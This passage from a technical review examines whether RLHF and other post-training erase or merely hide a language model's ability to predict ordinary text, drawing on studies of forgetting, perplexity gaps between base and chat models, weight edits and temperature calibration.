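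Suppose, for example, that the network gives the hometown "Boston" a score of 5, "Denver" 3 and "Lyon" 2, where Boston and Denver belong to A's half and Lyon to the other. Boston, the right answer, then has a probability of 0.84. If training on B′ adds 4 to the score of every answer in Lyon's half, Lyon's score rises to 6 and Boston's probability falls to 0.26. The log-loss on this token rises from 0.17 to 1.35 nats, although the network distinguishes Boston from Denver exactly as well as before. Subtracting 4 from the scores in Lyon's half restores the original probabilities.

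To explain where such a shift comes from, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores pairs of keys and values. The key represents a question and the value its answer. Each key has the form

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector μ is the same for all facts and represents what the questions have in common, such as the wording "The hometown of ... is". The vector e_i is random and specific to fact i. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys share. The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a *hidden state* h_i, an intermediate list of numbers. It then rescales h_i to a fixed length, a step called *normalisation* that all transformers include in some form. Finally, it multiplies the result by a second matrix to get a score for every answer.

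Training on new facts changes W₁, which also moves the hidden states of the old facts. Each new fact moves an old one in proportion to the overlap between their keys. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions hardly overlap, so for nearly every pair the overlap is close to α. The hidden state of an old fact a therefore moves at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

where δ̄ is the average error on the new facts, expressed as the direction in which their loss increases. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact it is, so all the old facts move together. When the new answers come from both halves, the errors largely cancel and δ̄ is small. When they all come from one half, the errors agree, and the shared movement raises the scores of that half.

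The network learns which half the new answers come from long before it learns the answers themselves, and recall of A collapses in the meantime. This happens because information shared by the new facts enters every hidden state with weight α, while information specific to one of n new facts enters its own state with weight 1/n. In the team's simulations, α was 0.5 and n was 128, so the shared information had 64 times the weight.

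Normalisation accounts for the recovery. Since the rescaled state has a fixed length, a larger shared shift leaves less of that length for the part that identifies a particular fact. At first this helps with the new facts, because their individual parts point to wrong answers. Once the network has learned the new facts, their individual parts point to the right answers, the shift gets in the way, and further training reduces it. If s is the size of the shift and σ the size of the individual part, then

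$$\frac{ds}{dt} \propto \sigma\,\gamma_{\mathrm{shared}} - s\,\gamma_{\mathrm{individual}}$$

The two γs measure how strongly each part favours the right answers to the new facts. γ_shared soon drops to about zero. γ_individual starts negative, which makes the shift grow, and later becomes positive, which makes it shrink. Without normalisation, the second term disappears, and recall of A never recovered in the simulations.

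The erosion has another cause, which is small changes specific to each old fact. These come mainly from new facts that happen to have similar keys. No term in the equations reverses them, so they accumulate as long as the new facts still produce errors. In this account, forgetting is the sum of a reversible loss of access, shared by all the old facts, and a lasting loss that differs from fact to fact.

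The transformer behaved as expected from the simple network. Palit and colleagues took the change in each old fact's scores and subtracted the average change over all the facts in A about the same attribute. This removed the collapse and left only the slow erosion. When they repeated this in a transformer with the feed-forward layers that language models normally have, recall at the lowest point rose from 53% to 99%.

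The account also explains why Deeb and Roger's kind of test can work. In the simple network, the team mixed 16 of the 128 old facts into the new training and measured recall of the other 112. When recall was lowest, this raised it from 17% to 50%, because repeating the 16 facts counteracted a shift that affected all 128. By the end of training, the benefit was small (62% with the repeated facts and 54% without). Practice on some facts can reverse the shared loss of access, but it cannot rebuild other facts that have eroded.

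### Removing one direction from the weights

Palit and colleagues then used OLMo 2 1B, a base model pretrained on real text. The old facts were 422 that could test recall, drawn from those the model had answered correctly in an initial check. Its recall of these was 87% before fine-tuning. They fine-tuned it on facts about invented people in some runs, and in others on facts about real products whose manufacturers it did not know.

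When the new facts were about invented people, recall of the old facts fell sharply, partly recovered and then declined again, as in the small networks. When the new facts were about real products, recall of the old facts never recovered during training. Palit and colleagues think this is because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift keeps helping with the new facts and training does not reduce it. They acknowledge that the two sets of new facts differ in other ways too, and that they tested only one pretrained model.

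They then tried to remove the shift from the weights directly. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix is itself a matrix, and we can write it as a sum of simple pieces, ordered from largest to smallest:

$$\Delta W = c_1 u_1 v_1^{\top} + c_2 u_2 v_2^{\top} + \dots$$

Each piece responds only to the part of its input along one direction v, and its output lies along one direction u. If all the new facts change the weights in the same way, that shared change should make up most of the first piece. The team subtracted the first piece from each of 112 matrices in the fine-tuned model. As a control, they subtracted a random piece of the same size. The table shows recall of the old facts.

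| New facts | Training steps | No edit | Largest piece removed | Random piece removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The removed piece accounted for only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing it restored most of the lost recall, even for real products, for which further training had never done so. The apparent steady erosion in those runs was mostly a shift that training had left in place.

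The edit also reduced the model's recall of the facts it had just learned. After 400 steps, recall fell from 90% to 40% for invented people and from 100% to 66% for real products. To check whether the edit only moves the model back to an earlier point in its training, Palit and colleagues compared edited and unedited models with the same recall of the new facts. When recall of new products was 34%, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts, and the unedited model at the corresponding point in training recalled 73%.

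The team also tracked the model's loss on a fixed sample of ordinary text, 64 passages of 512 tokens each. Fine-tuning raised the loss, but removing the largest piece kept it close to its original value. At least in this model, then, part of the rise came from a single direction in each matrix. The sample was small and the fine-tuning was on short factual statements, so the result shows only that this can happen.

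If RLHF causes a similar shift, it would probably not reverse by itself. The phrases and layout of an assistant's answers keep earning reward on nearly every prompt, just as the kind of product remains a clue to its manufacturer. On this analogy, the ability to predict ordinary text could stay hidden however long RLHF continued. But Palit and colleagues describe their simple network as deliberately extreme, and the analogy is not a measurement of RLHF.

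### When there is no room for both

Old knowledge can stay hidden in a network only if the network has room for it alongside the new. Marek and colleagues studied what happens when there isn't enough room. They cite an earlier estimate that transformers store 2 to 4 bits per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). A network with 6 million parameters would hold 12 to 24 million bits, or at most 3 megabytes.

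The team trained networks of this size on mixtures of English and Spanish. One network read 100 billion tokens, about 17,000 per parameter. Another read only 20 tokens per parameter, a common recommendation for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The team then trained both further on Spanish, with a KL penalty for changes in each network's predictions on text it had generated before this further training.

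The lightly trained network improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. For the heavily trained network, adjusting the penalty only traded accuracy in one language for accuracy in the other. With a weak penalty it learned Spanish but got worse at English, and with a strong penalty it kept its English but learned less Spanish. The same limit had appeared in pretraining, where no mixture of the two languages gave a low loss on both. Larger networks that started from the same pretraining loss forgot less.

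This is forced forgetting, because a full network has to lose something old to store something new, whatever the training method. It is also the clearest case here of a network getting worse at predicting ordinary text, since Marek and colleagues measured log-loss on English web pages. They did not measure how quickly English would return, but restoring it in a full network should make Spanish worse again. That would distinguish forced forgetting from a shared shift, which the network could in principle undo without losing what it had learned.

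It is unclear whether this applies to RLHF models. Llama 3 8B was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. That is far above the common recommendation and far below the saturated network's 17,000, although some small released models have even higher ratios. By the estimate above, 8 billion parameters could store 16 to 32 billion bits. If post-training required the network to store a million dialogues at 1,000 bits each (both figures are invented), they would take up 3% to 6% of that capacity. Even a full network would then have to lose only a small part of its knowledge. This estimate is crude because the capacity figures were measured on memorised information, and an assistant's behaviour is not a list of things to memorise.

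Marek and colleagues also found that limited capacity was not the usual cause of forgetting. When they trained a 205-million-parameter network further on mathematics, a KL penalty on earlier text nearly eliminated forgetting, so most of the forgetting without the penalty was avoidable. Predictions on the old text had changed because the training objective did not penalize such changes. The KL penalty in RLHF does not directly protect predictions on ordinary documents in this way.

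Long pretraining may also make networks more fragile. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned them on the same instructions. Afterward, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens scored more than 2% worse on several standard tests than the version trained on 2.3 trillion, even though it had been the better model before fine-tuning. They found no such reversal in OLMo-7B with up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining.

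To find the cause, they trained small networks on web text for different lengths of time and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity on web text more in networks that had trained longer. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had the same effect, whether the new material was mathematics, code or questions and answers. Random noise contains nothing for a network to store, so competition for space can't explain the damage from noise. Networks seem to become more sensitive to any change in their weights as pretraining goes on.

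The size of a prediction gap is therefore a poor guide to how much RLHF has overwritten. Two base models given identical post-training could have different gaps because one was pretrained for longer. Springer and colleagues treat the rise in perplexity as a sign that pretrained knowledge was lost, but they did not test whether it could be recovered. They left reinforcement learning for later research.

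### Three tests for an RLHF model

These experiments suggest three ways to test whether the ability to predict ordinary text survived. All three need some adapting, because nobody planted that ability as a list of separate facts.

We can measure how quickly an RLHF model regains its ability to predict ordinary text by training it on such text and counting the tokens it needs to match the base model's log-loss. We can then compare that count with the number needed by an earlier checkpoint of the same base model, saved when its log-loss was as high as the RLHF model's is now and had never been lower. An untrained network would be a useless comparison because any model that knows English would easily beat it. If the RLHF model needs far fewer tokens than the checkpoint, much of its lost accuracy was latent. If both need about the same number, the accuracy was erased in practical terms, though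 Jain and colleagues' counting networks show that retraining can be slow even when a small edit would suffice. The test requires early checkpoints, which OLMo's developer has released, and both models should train at the same learning rate.

Transfer to independent material means training on one kind of text and testing on another, such as recipes and court judgments. Testing on new documents of the same kind is not enough, because a model can learn the style of news reports from other news reports. Recipes and court judgments still share a language, so the base model should get the same training for comparison. Suppose the base model has a log-loss of 2.00 nats on court judgments and the RLHF model 2.30, and that after training on recipes they have 2.02 and 2.08 (these figures are invented). The gap has shrunk from 0.30 to 0.06 nats, a recovery fraction of 80%, and recipes can hardly have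 taught the RLHF model that much about court judgments. A gap that did not shrink would be harder to interpret, because the accuracy might be gone or RLHF might have affected the two kinds of text differently.

Anyone who has the weights of both models can also remove part of the update. Removing all of it would return the base model, so the test is to remove a small part and measure how much of the gap in accuracy on ordinary text closes. Palit and colleagues' edit is a natural starting point because it selects the part to remove by size alone, without using any test text. In a 2,000-by-2,000 matrix, the largest piece takes about 4,000 numbers to describe, a thousandth of what the whole matrix contains. One control is to remove a random piece of the same size. Another is to shrink the whole update by a constant factor until the model is as good an assistant as the edited one. If removing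 the largest piece restores more accuracy on ordinary text than shrinking does, then a good part of the gap came from a change that was added on top of the old predictor and left it largely intact.

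## How much worse RLHF models predict ordinary text

Several teams have compared how well released base models and their assistant versions predict the same documents. In all of these comparisons, the assistant predicts ordinary text worse on average, and where exact figures are available, the gap is a few tenths of a nat. That is a large gap, since roughly doubling a model's size can improve prediction by less.

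### Nine collections of text

Li and colleagues compared Llama 2 with two assistants built on it, Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Tulu 2. They also compared OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with its RLHF version. They measured perplexity on nine collections of text in four groups.

| Group | Collections |
|---|---|
| Typical pretraining text | Wikipedia, C4 (web pages), arXiv papers |
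| Text newer than the models | BBC news, arXiv papers |
| Instruction data | Humpback |
| Chat data | Anthropic Helpful, Anthropic Harmless, OASST1 |

The assistants had higher perplexity than their base models in all four groups. The newer text is a useful check because a base model may have partly memorised the Wikipedia articles in the test, but it can't have memorised news stories published after its training.

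Li and colleagues put most weight on the chat and instruction data. They argue that if an assistant predicts even conversations worse than its base model does, RLHF has done something other than teach it what conversations look like. That seems right, but two features of chat data make the result less surprising. The data contains users' messages, which developers often leave out of the training loss. It also contains answers by other people and models, and preference training may have taught the assistant not to answer that way. The RLHF models had lower perplexity on text they had written themselves than the base models had on theirs.

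### The size of the gap

Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, repeated the comparison on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open pretraining collection of web pages, code, academic papers, books and encyclopedia articles. They used Llama 2 again and the newer OLMo 2. The last column of the table shows the differences in log-loss, calculated from their perplexities.

| Model | Perplexity per word | Change from the 7B base model (nats per word) |
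|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.86 | – |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 13.91 | +0.34 |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.77 | −0.12 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.80 | – |
| OLMo 2 7B after DPO | 12.76 | +0.26 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 8.76 | −0.11 |

Post-training lowered Llama 2's accuracy about three times as much as going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised it. For OLMo 2, the loss was more than twice the gain from the same increase in size. These figures are per word, and many words have more than one token, so the gap per token is somewhat smaller.

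An ideal reward tilt would not easily produce a gap this large. In the earlier example with β at 0.1, the tilt could add at most 40 nats to the log-loss of a whole text. Llama 2 Chat's gap of 0.34 nats per word adds up to 340 nats over 1,000 words. Meta may have used a much weaker penalty or a wider range of rewards than in this example, and the supervised step may have caused much of the gap. Still, a side effect of training on chats fits the figures better than a reward tilt does.

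For more recent models there is Yuan, Shao and Li (2025), in *Information Capacity*, who approached the question through file compression. A compressor that uses a language model needs about −log₂ p bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so better prediction makes smaller files. They scored models with an index that also takes the cost of running the model into account:

$$IC = \frac{C - L + b}{\log_2 N}$$

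C is the average size in bits of a token's text before compression, L is the log-loss in bits per token, b is a constant (−24 for the main collection), and N is the number of arithmetic operations per token. The index was 0.17628 for the base version of Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from 2025, and 0.15995 for the Instruct version.

We can convert the index back into log-loss if we assume that the Instruct version has the same C and N as the base model. The base model has C = 32.94, N of about 64 billion and a log-loss L of 2.61 bits per token. The Instruct version's log-loss would then be 3.20 bits per token, which is 0.59 bits (0.41 nats) higher. In Yuan and colleagues' figures, the Qwen3 base models with 8 billion and 1.7 billion parameters differ by 0.37 bits per token.

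Yuan and colleagues found that scores also fell after post-training in other recent models, including Qwen3, and that the drops were larger in the latest ones. They attribute the larger drops to more elaborate reinforcement learning, but their data can't establish this, because the Instruct versions also went through supervised training. Newer models also tend to be pretrained for longer, which Springer and colleagues found makes a network more sensitive to any later change. The OLMo 2 assistant in Tjuatja and Neubig's table already had most of the gap that Llama 2 Chat had, although it had been through supervised training and DPO but not the reinforcement learning stage that comes next in the OLMo 2 recipe.

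Some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss and Microsoft's Phi-4, have no public base version, so only their developers can measure how the RLHF version compares with the base. For models released in 2026, there seem to be no such comparisons yet, even where both versions are public.

### Which step does the damage

The literature also seems to lack measurements of log-loss on the same documents after each stage of post-training. One reason may be that developers switch metrics after pretraining. For example, *PLM* (2025), a report on a small model for low-powered devices, gives perplexity for three phases of pretraining but benchmark scores for supervised training and reinforcement learning.

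Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) provide the closest thing to a stage-by-stage record in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, though they were studying whether one can tell that a model was trained on a particular document. They paired similar documents and randomly chose one from each pair to insert into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining. For comparison, they used the Allen Institute's own run, which had the same data in the same order without the insertions. They then put both models through identical post-training and scored the raw documents at each stage, with no chat template.

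Reading a document once raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token, relative to the change for a paired document the model had not read. This advantage fell to 0.0155 (70% of the original) after supervised training. It rose to 0.0199 (90%) after DPO and was 0.0196 (89%) after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

Two thirds of the advantage that had disappeared after supervised training came back during DPO, although the preference pairs used in DPO could hardly have taught the model those documents. Since a coin flip decided which document in each pair of documents the model read, an average advantage of this size must come from a stored trace. By the definition used here, the part of the trace that came back was latent after supervised training.

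It is less clear how far this carries over to text prediction in general. Banaei and colleagues report the difference between two models with the same post-training, so any rise in log-loss that both models share cancels out. The correlation between a pair's advantage before and after post-training was also weaker after DPO (0.34) than after supervised training (0.59). Although the average advantage recovered, the differences between documents moved further from their original values. But the team has scored thousands of ordinary documents at every stage and plans to release the log-probabilities of every token, which anyone could use to compute each model's log-loss at each stage.

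There is better stage-by-stage evidence on how a model's own answers narrow during training. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared one-word answers to 96 prompts with those of 105 other models. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B was 5.88 bits away from the answers typical of these models. Supervised training reduced the distance to 2.44 bits, then DPO reduced it only to 2.18 and reinforcement learning to 2.15. The variety of the model's answers fell along with the distance. This fits the finding in *Retaining by Doing* that supervised training causes more forgetting than reinforcement learning does. But the census measured what a model writes when asked, and a model could narrow its answers without getting worse at predicting a news story.

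OLMo 3 would allow a direct test of which training stage causes the gap. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) lists 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model, including the base model and versions saved after supervised training, DPO and reinforcement learning. Six versions were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. If those six predict ordinary documents about as well as the base model while the supervised versions don't, most of the gap in the usual training sequence probably comes from imitating example answers.

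### Worse ranking as well as worse probabilities

Overconfidence alone can raise log-loss. When Yuan and colleagues ran the base model Qwen3-8B at a temperature of 0.7, its log-loss rose from 2.87 to 3.17 bits per token, although its ranking of the tokens by probability stayed the same. An RLHF model might likewise have kept the right ranking and only distorted the probabilities.

Li and colleagues tested this with a guessing game that ignores probabilities. The model ranks all possible next tokens, and its score is the number of wrong tokens it ranks above the right one. They compared Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat on LAMBADA, a collection of story passages in which the task is to predict the last word.

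| Model | Exact match | Average wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.41% | 7.62 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.70% | 9.99 |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.60% | 6.18 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 66.47% | 8.64 |

Changing the temperature never reorders the tokens, so if RLHF had only sharpened or flattened the distribution, the chat models would have needed the same number of guesses as the base models. They needed about 2.4 more on average, so adjusting the temperature can't undo all of the damage.

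The two sizes seem to have got worse in different ways. If an exact match means no wrong guesses, the base 7B model averaged about 24 wrong guesses on the passages it missed and the chat version about 23, but the chat version missed more passages. The two 70B models missed about the same number of passages, but the average on those passages rose from about 19 wrong guesses for the base model to about 26 for the chat version. RLHF did not just move a few tokens typical of assistants to the top of every list at either size, because exact match would then have fallen to almost nothing.

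This is weak evidence for a general claim, because it comes from one dataset, with one word tested per passage, and one family of models. The base 70B model also scored slightly lower on exact match than the base 7B model, which is odd for a model ten times the size, so the drop of about one point at 70B may well be noise. A worse ranking also doesn't mean that the network has lost the better one. The shared shift in the hometown example put a wrong answer first too, and it was reversible.

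The loss is also uneven. Tjuatja and Neubig automatically grouped words by context and by the probabilities that two models gave them, and kept only the groups with large and consistent differences. They found 26 such groups when comparing Llama 2 7B with its chat version, and the chat version predicted better in 17 of them. It was better on features of narrative style, markup and some common grammatical constructions, while the base model was better on source attributions and the formatting of archives. The OLMo 2 assistant predicted set phrases such as "have a word with" better than its base model did.

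The count of 17 out of 26 doesn't contradict the higher perplexity, because Tjuatja and Neubig characterised each group by at most 50 words and did not weight groups by how much of the text they cover. The pattern may arise because set phrases have one likely continuation, so a model predicts them better when it puts more probability on its first choice, but doing the same for names and dates in a citation makes its predictions worse. Nobody seems to have checked this explanation. The pattern does suggest that some of the average gap is the net result of gains and losses, so restoring the base model's predictions would make the assistant worse at predicting some kinds of words.

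### Confidence on a model's own text

Li and colleagues' RLHF models gave their most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9 when they continued their own text, far more than the base models did. Low diversity explains only part of this. The team adjusted sampling from the 70B chat model until its output was roughly as varied as the base model's, and the base model was still less confident. This was true even on text the base model generated by always choosing its most likely token.

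The RLHF models' worse predictions of human text can't come from ruling out most of the vocabulary, because on that text they assigned probabilities above 10⁻⁸ to slightly more tokens than the base models did. But this threshold is low, since a token at that probability has a log-loss of 18 nats. The count therefore describes only the far tail of the distribution, and a model can have a longer tail and still put too much probability on its first choice.

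Li and colleagues attribute the confidence to long phrases that recur across a model's answers, which they call *anchor spans*. To find these spans, they collected 100 answers to each of 80 prompts and aligned the answers with software that biologists use to compare DNA sequences. A span had to be at least 30 characters long and occur at the same aligned position in at least a fifth of the answers. On average, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of an RLHF model's answers to a prompt.

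The idea that these spans serve as scaffolding convincingly explains how assistants write, but not how the spans would cause the prediction gap. BBC stories don't answer any of those prompts, and the model's uncertainty on such stories, which anchor spans should affect, is close to the base model's. If anchor spans caused the gap, it should be largest on documents that open like an assistant's answer and then stop resembling one, but Li and colleagues did not split their corpora that way.

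### Questions answered before and missed after

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) counts questions instead of tokens. It covers 12 public benchmarks and almost 30 combinations of model and further training. It counts the questions that a model answered correctly before the training and wrongly after it, and those it answered wrongly before and correctly after. An average score doesn't show these changes when they cancel out.

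Most of the questions were multiple choice, so some of the movement is luck. If a model has accuracy a and guesses among k options whenever it doesn't know the answer, its wrong answers are the guesses that failed, and a share (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions must be guesses that succeeded. The team subtracted the forgetting expected from luck alone:

$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k - 1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

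Suppose a model's accuracy on four-option questions falls from 80% to 70%, with 15% of the questions turning from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right (invented figures). About 6.7% of the questions were lucky guesses before, and 30% of those would be wrong afterwards, which is 2% of all questions. Forgetting is then 13% instead of 15%. This correction is probably too small, because the model likely still has to guess on the questions it had to guess before. A guess fails 75% of the time, so luck would account for 5% of all questions instead of 2%.

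Ordinary instruction tuning brought substantial gains in mathematics but caused low to moderate forgetting, which was greatest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training base models to reason step by step caused similar forgetting and larger gains. Larger models generally forgot less. Averaging a tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from is a crude way to remove part of the update. For two of the three models tested, including even a small share of the old weights made performance worse.

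These results are milder than the perplexity figures, but they measure something different. The models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer, sampled with some randomness. Tuned models got their chat template where one existed, and base models got a few worked examples to show the format. A correct answer therefore required the fact, sound reasoning and the expected format. The format mattered a good deal, since some models trained on code put their answers inside Python programs and others gave a number where the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge that what they count as forgetting may be a failure to elicit knowledge the model still has, and that gains may come from better elicitation of knowledge it already had.

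Measuring log-loss on a news story requires no set format or sampling, but the result depends on more than facts. It also depends on the newspaper's phrasing, how it uses quotations and where it breaks paragraphs. An assistant could recall every fact in the story and still have lost the ability to predict these features. Performance on benchmarks and on text prediction can easily move in opposite directions, so low forgetting on benchmarks is not evidence that text prediction is intact.

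### What else could produce a gap

Some of the gap may come from forgetting memorised documents. A base model was probably trained on much of Dolma or Wikipedia, and post-training might make it forget those texts without harming its general ability to predict. Banaei and colleagues' figures suggest that this contributes little for most documents. Seeing a document once in training improved prediction by about 0.02 nats per token, and nearly nine tenths of that gain remained after post-training. Forgetting could matter more for texts that occur many times in the training data, because the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies and reached 0.73 nats per token at 32 copies. The gap on new BBC stories can't come from forgetting the stories, because they weren't in the training data.

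By contrast, dialogue in the pretraining data might hide part of the gap. Some recent base models have trained on synthetic instructions, which makes them a less pure baseline. The developers of Seed-OSS also released a base model trained without such data, so Yuan and colleagues could compare the two. Its index was 0.17633, against 0.17628 for the standard base model. By the formula above, the instruction data worsened prediction by about 0.002 bits per token, some 300 times less than post-training did. This suggests that the instruction data hides little of the gap for Seed-OSS, but other developers may use more of it or use it differently, and few release a version without it.

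The input format is harder to rule out as a cause of the worse predictions. Li and colleagues do not report whether they started their documents with a BOS token or wrapped them in a chat template. Yuan and colleagues did not score the first token of each text because the model had no context for it, which suggests that they supplied no BOS token. An assistant that has seen a BOS token and a role marker at the start of every training dialogue may perform badly when both are missing. Adding a chat template creates a different problem, because it presents the document as a user's message or the assistant's answer.

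The effect of the missing tokens depends on how long they disrupt the assistant's predictions. Suppose the assistant loses an extra 3 nats on each of the first 10 tokens and then recovers (the figures are invented). Over 1,024 tokens, the text length Yuan and colleagues used, the average loss would rise by only 0.03 nats, far too little to explain a gap of 0.41. If the assistant instead processes the whole document as an unusual chat, its loss rises on every token and the layout could explain much more of the gap. Plotting the gap between the two models against position in the document would distinguish these cases. A gap that soon closes points to the missing tokens, while one that is as wide at token 1,000 as at token 100 needs another explanation.

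## What returns when only the prompt or the temperature changes

If an RLHF model predicts documents badly because their layout is unfamiliar, a better prompt should close part of the prediction gap. Changing only the prompt or the temperature doesn't retrain the network, so a recovery is the clearest evidence that the model still had the ability.

A prompt can supply information about the text. A BOS token supplies none because it is the same for every document, and a single temperature for all texts is only one number. A header with a newspaper's name does describe the text, so it would help the base model too, and a fair test gives it to both models. Suppose the header lowers the base model's log-loss from 2.30 to 2.25 nats and the RLHF model's from 2.70 to 2.45 (invented figures). The RLHF model improves by 0.25 nats, but the gap between the models shrinks only from 0.40 to 0.20, a recovery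 fraction of one half.

Failing to recover an ability by prompting proves much less than succeeding, because nobody can try every prompt and an ability may be intact even if no prompt can reach it. Jain and colleagues' counting network, for example, gave wrong answers when asked for a number that it still computed correctly. So when the researcher Jack Morris reported that prompting failed to turn OpenAI's gpt-oss back into a base model, the weights might still have contained the base model's predictions.

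### Text from a single BOS token

Marek and colleagues prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only a BOS token, and it wrote what looks like pretraining text. They wanted text for the model to rehearse while it learned something new, so that it would not forget what it had learned before. They were not testing for latent ability. They could have collected the model's answers to prompts instead, but they saw no way to choose prompts that cover everything in pretraining. A lone BOS token imitates the start of a pretraining document, so they did not have to choose any.

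The team then trained the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Ordinary training lowered its average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Adding a KL penalty for changing its predictions on its own BOS samples almost eliminated the drop. Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data, so the team also tried the penalty on OLMo 3's pretraining data, and it worked equally well.

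This result is only limited evidence about the base model. The penalty compares the model with the assistant it was before the Verilog training, so it preserves any damage that RLHF had already done. If another developer's data works equally well, the samples only need to draw on much of what the assistant has learned, and don't have to closely resemble Llama's own pretraining data.

Ordinary next-token training on the OLMo 3 data, without the KL penalty, caused more forgetting than using no protection. Marek and colleagues suggest that it forced the model to learn an entirely new distribution. The assistant may no longer have predicted documents as its base model had. Alternatively, the base model might have reacted the same way, because OLMo's data differs from Llama's. Repeating the experiment with the base model would help distinguish these explanations.

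Other models' BOS samples show clearer traces of later training. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) reports that samples from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, often contain the word "Wait". The word is common in reasoning models' output, but here it appears without a question in the prompt.

In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) compared BOS samples with other text for rehearsal. They trained three assistants with 3 to 4 billion parameters on short answers about new facts from either technical documents or biomedical articles. Without rehearsal, scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 28.1 points. A KL penalty on BOS samples reduced the fall to 9.2 points, and the same penalty on an equal amount of the assistants' own answers to general instructions reduced it to 2.4.

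The difference depended heavily on the model. After training on biomedical facts, SmolLM3 lost 5.3 points with BOS samples and 4.3 with its own answers, while Phi-4-mini lost 14.0 with BOS samples and 1.4 with its own answers. So at least in Phi-4-mini, a penalty that limits changes to predictions after a BOS token still lets much of the chat behaviour change. This would make sense if the network behaves differently after a BOS token than in chat, as a model with a separate way of handling documents would. The result doesn't show whether such a model predicts documents as accurately as its base model did.

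### The missing comparison

Marek and colleagues do not compare the log-loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that of its base model. Convincing samples cannot replace this comparison. Suppose a base model writes 100 kinds of document equally often, and its RLHF version writes only 50 of them, equally often and exactly as the base model does. Every sample would look right, and the base model's log-probability for each whole document would be only log 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than the RLHF model's. The other 50 kinds would never appear among the samples, and the RLHF model's loss on them could be very large.

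Anyone could run the comparison, since Meta has released both versions of the model. Both models would score the same recent news stories, each placed directly after a BOS token. Scoring the stories again without the BOS token, and again inside a chat template, would show how much of the gap between the models comes from the input format.

### What uncertainty about the type of text can cost

A model's loss can also be higher because the start of a text doesn't indicate what kind of text it is. In experiments with small models, Marek and colleagues began each rehearsal text with a marker for the corpus it imitated, instead of a common BOS token. They explain that a common token wouldn't indicate which corpus the next token should come from, so the measured loss would rise even if the model had forgotten nothing.

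An assistant faces a similar ambiguity, because both chats and documents can follow a BOS token. Perhaps RLHF left the base model's predictor intact and only made the network expect a chat. We can calculate how much this would cost. Let p(x) be the base model's probability for a whole text x, and c(x) the probability under a separate model of chats. If the network combines them ideally and starts with a weight w on documents, its probability for the text is

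$$q(x) = w\,p(x) + (1-w)\,c(x)$$

The chat term can't be negative, so q(x) is at least w p(x), and therefore

$$-\log q(x) \le -\log p(x) + \log \frac{1}{w}$$

The extra loss over a whole text of any length is at most log(1/w), where w is the weight on documents. If that weight is one in a thousand, the limit is 6.9 nats, or 0.007 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The extra loss is this small because the opening words of a news story soon show that the text is not a chat.

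The measured gaps are much larger. The estimated gap for Seed-OSS-36B was 0.41 nats per token on texts of 1,024 tokens, or about 420 nats per text. A gap that large would require w to be about 10⁻¹⁸², which is implausibly small for an expectation about what follows. An intact predictor with an ideal switch therefore can't explain the gap.

A real network may switch to predicting documents less well than this. A clearer cue, such as a BOS token or a headline, could then recover much of the lost ability to predict ordinary text. If RLHF changed the document predictor itself, the cue would recover little.

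### One temperature for several tests

The best-known recovery without changing the weights is in *calibration*, the match between a model's probabilities and how often it is right. When a calibrated model gives answers a probability of 0.8, 80% of them are correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested this on multiple-choice questions with lettered options, so the model only had to assign probabilities to a few tokens. The largest base models, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated in this format.

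RLHF models made from the same base models were badly calibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. If a base model gave four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, and RLHF multiplied all its scores by 2.5, the probabilities would become 0.91, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.002. A temperature of 2.5 would reverse that change.

A single temperature that works for all three tests can't supply the answers to their questions, so the RLHF models must have kept roughly the right odds between the options but exaggerated them. Kadavath and colleagues also point to earlier tests of gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature.

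The formula for the ideal RLHF model suggests why a single temperature could work here. Suppose the reward for each answer is proportional to the logarithm of its base probability, so that r = a log p_base for some positive number a. Then

$$p^* \propto p_{\mathrm{base}}\, e^{r/\beta} = p_{\mathrm{base}}^{\,1 + a/\beta}$$

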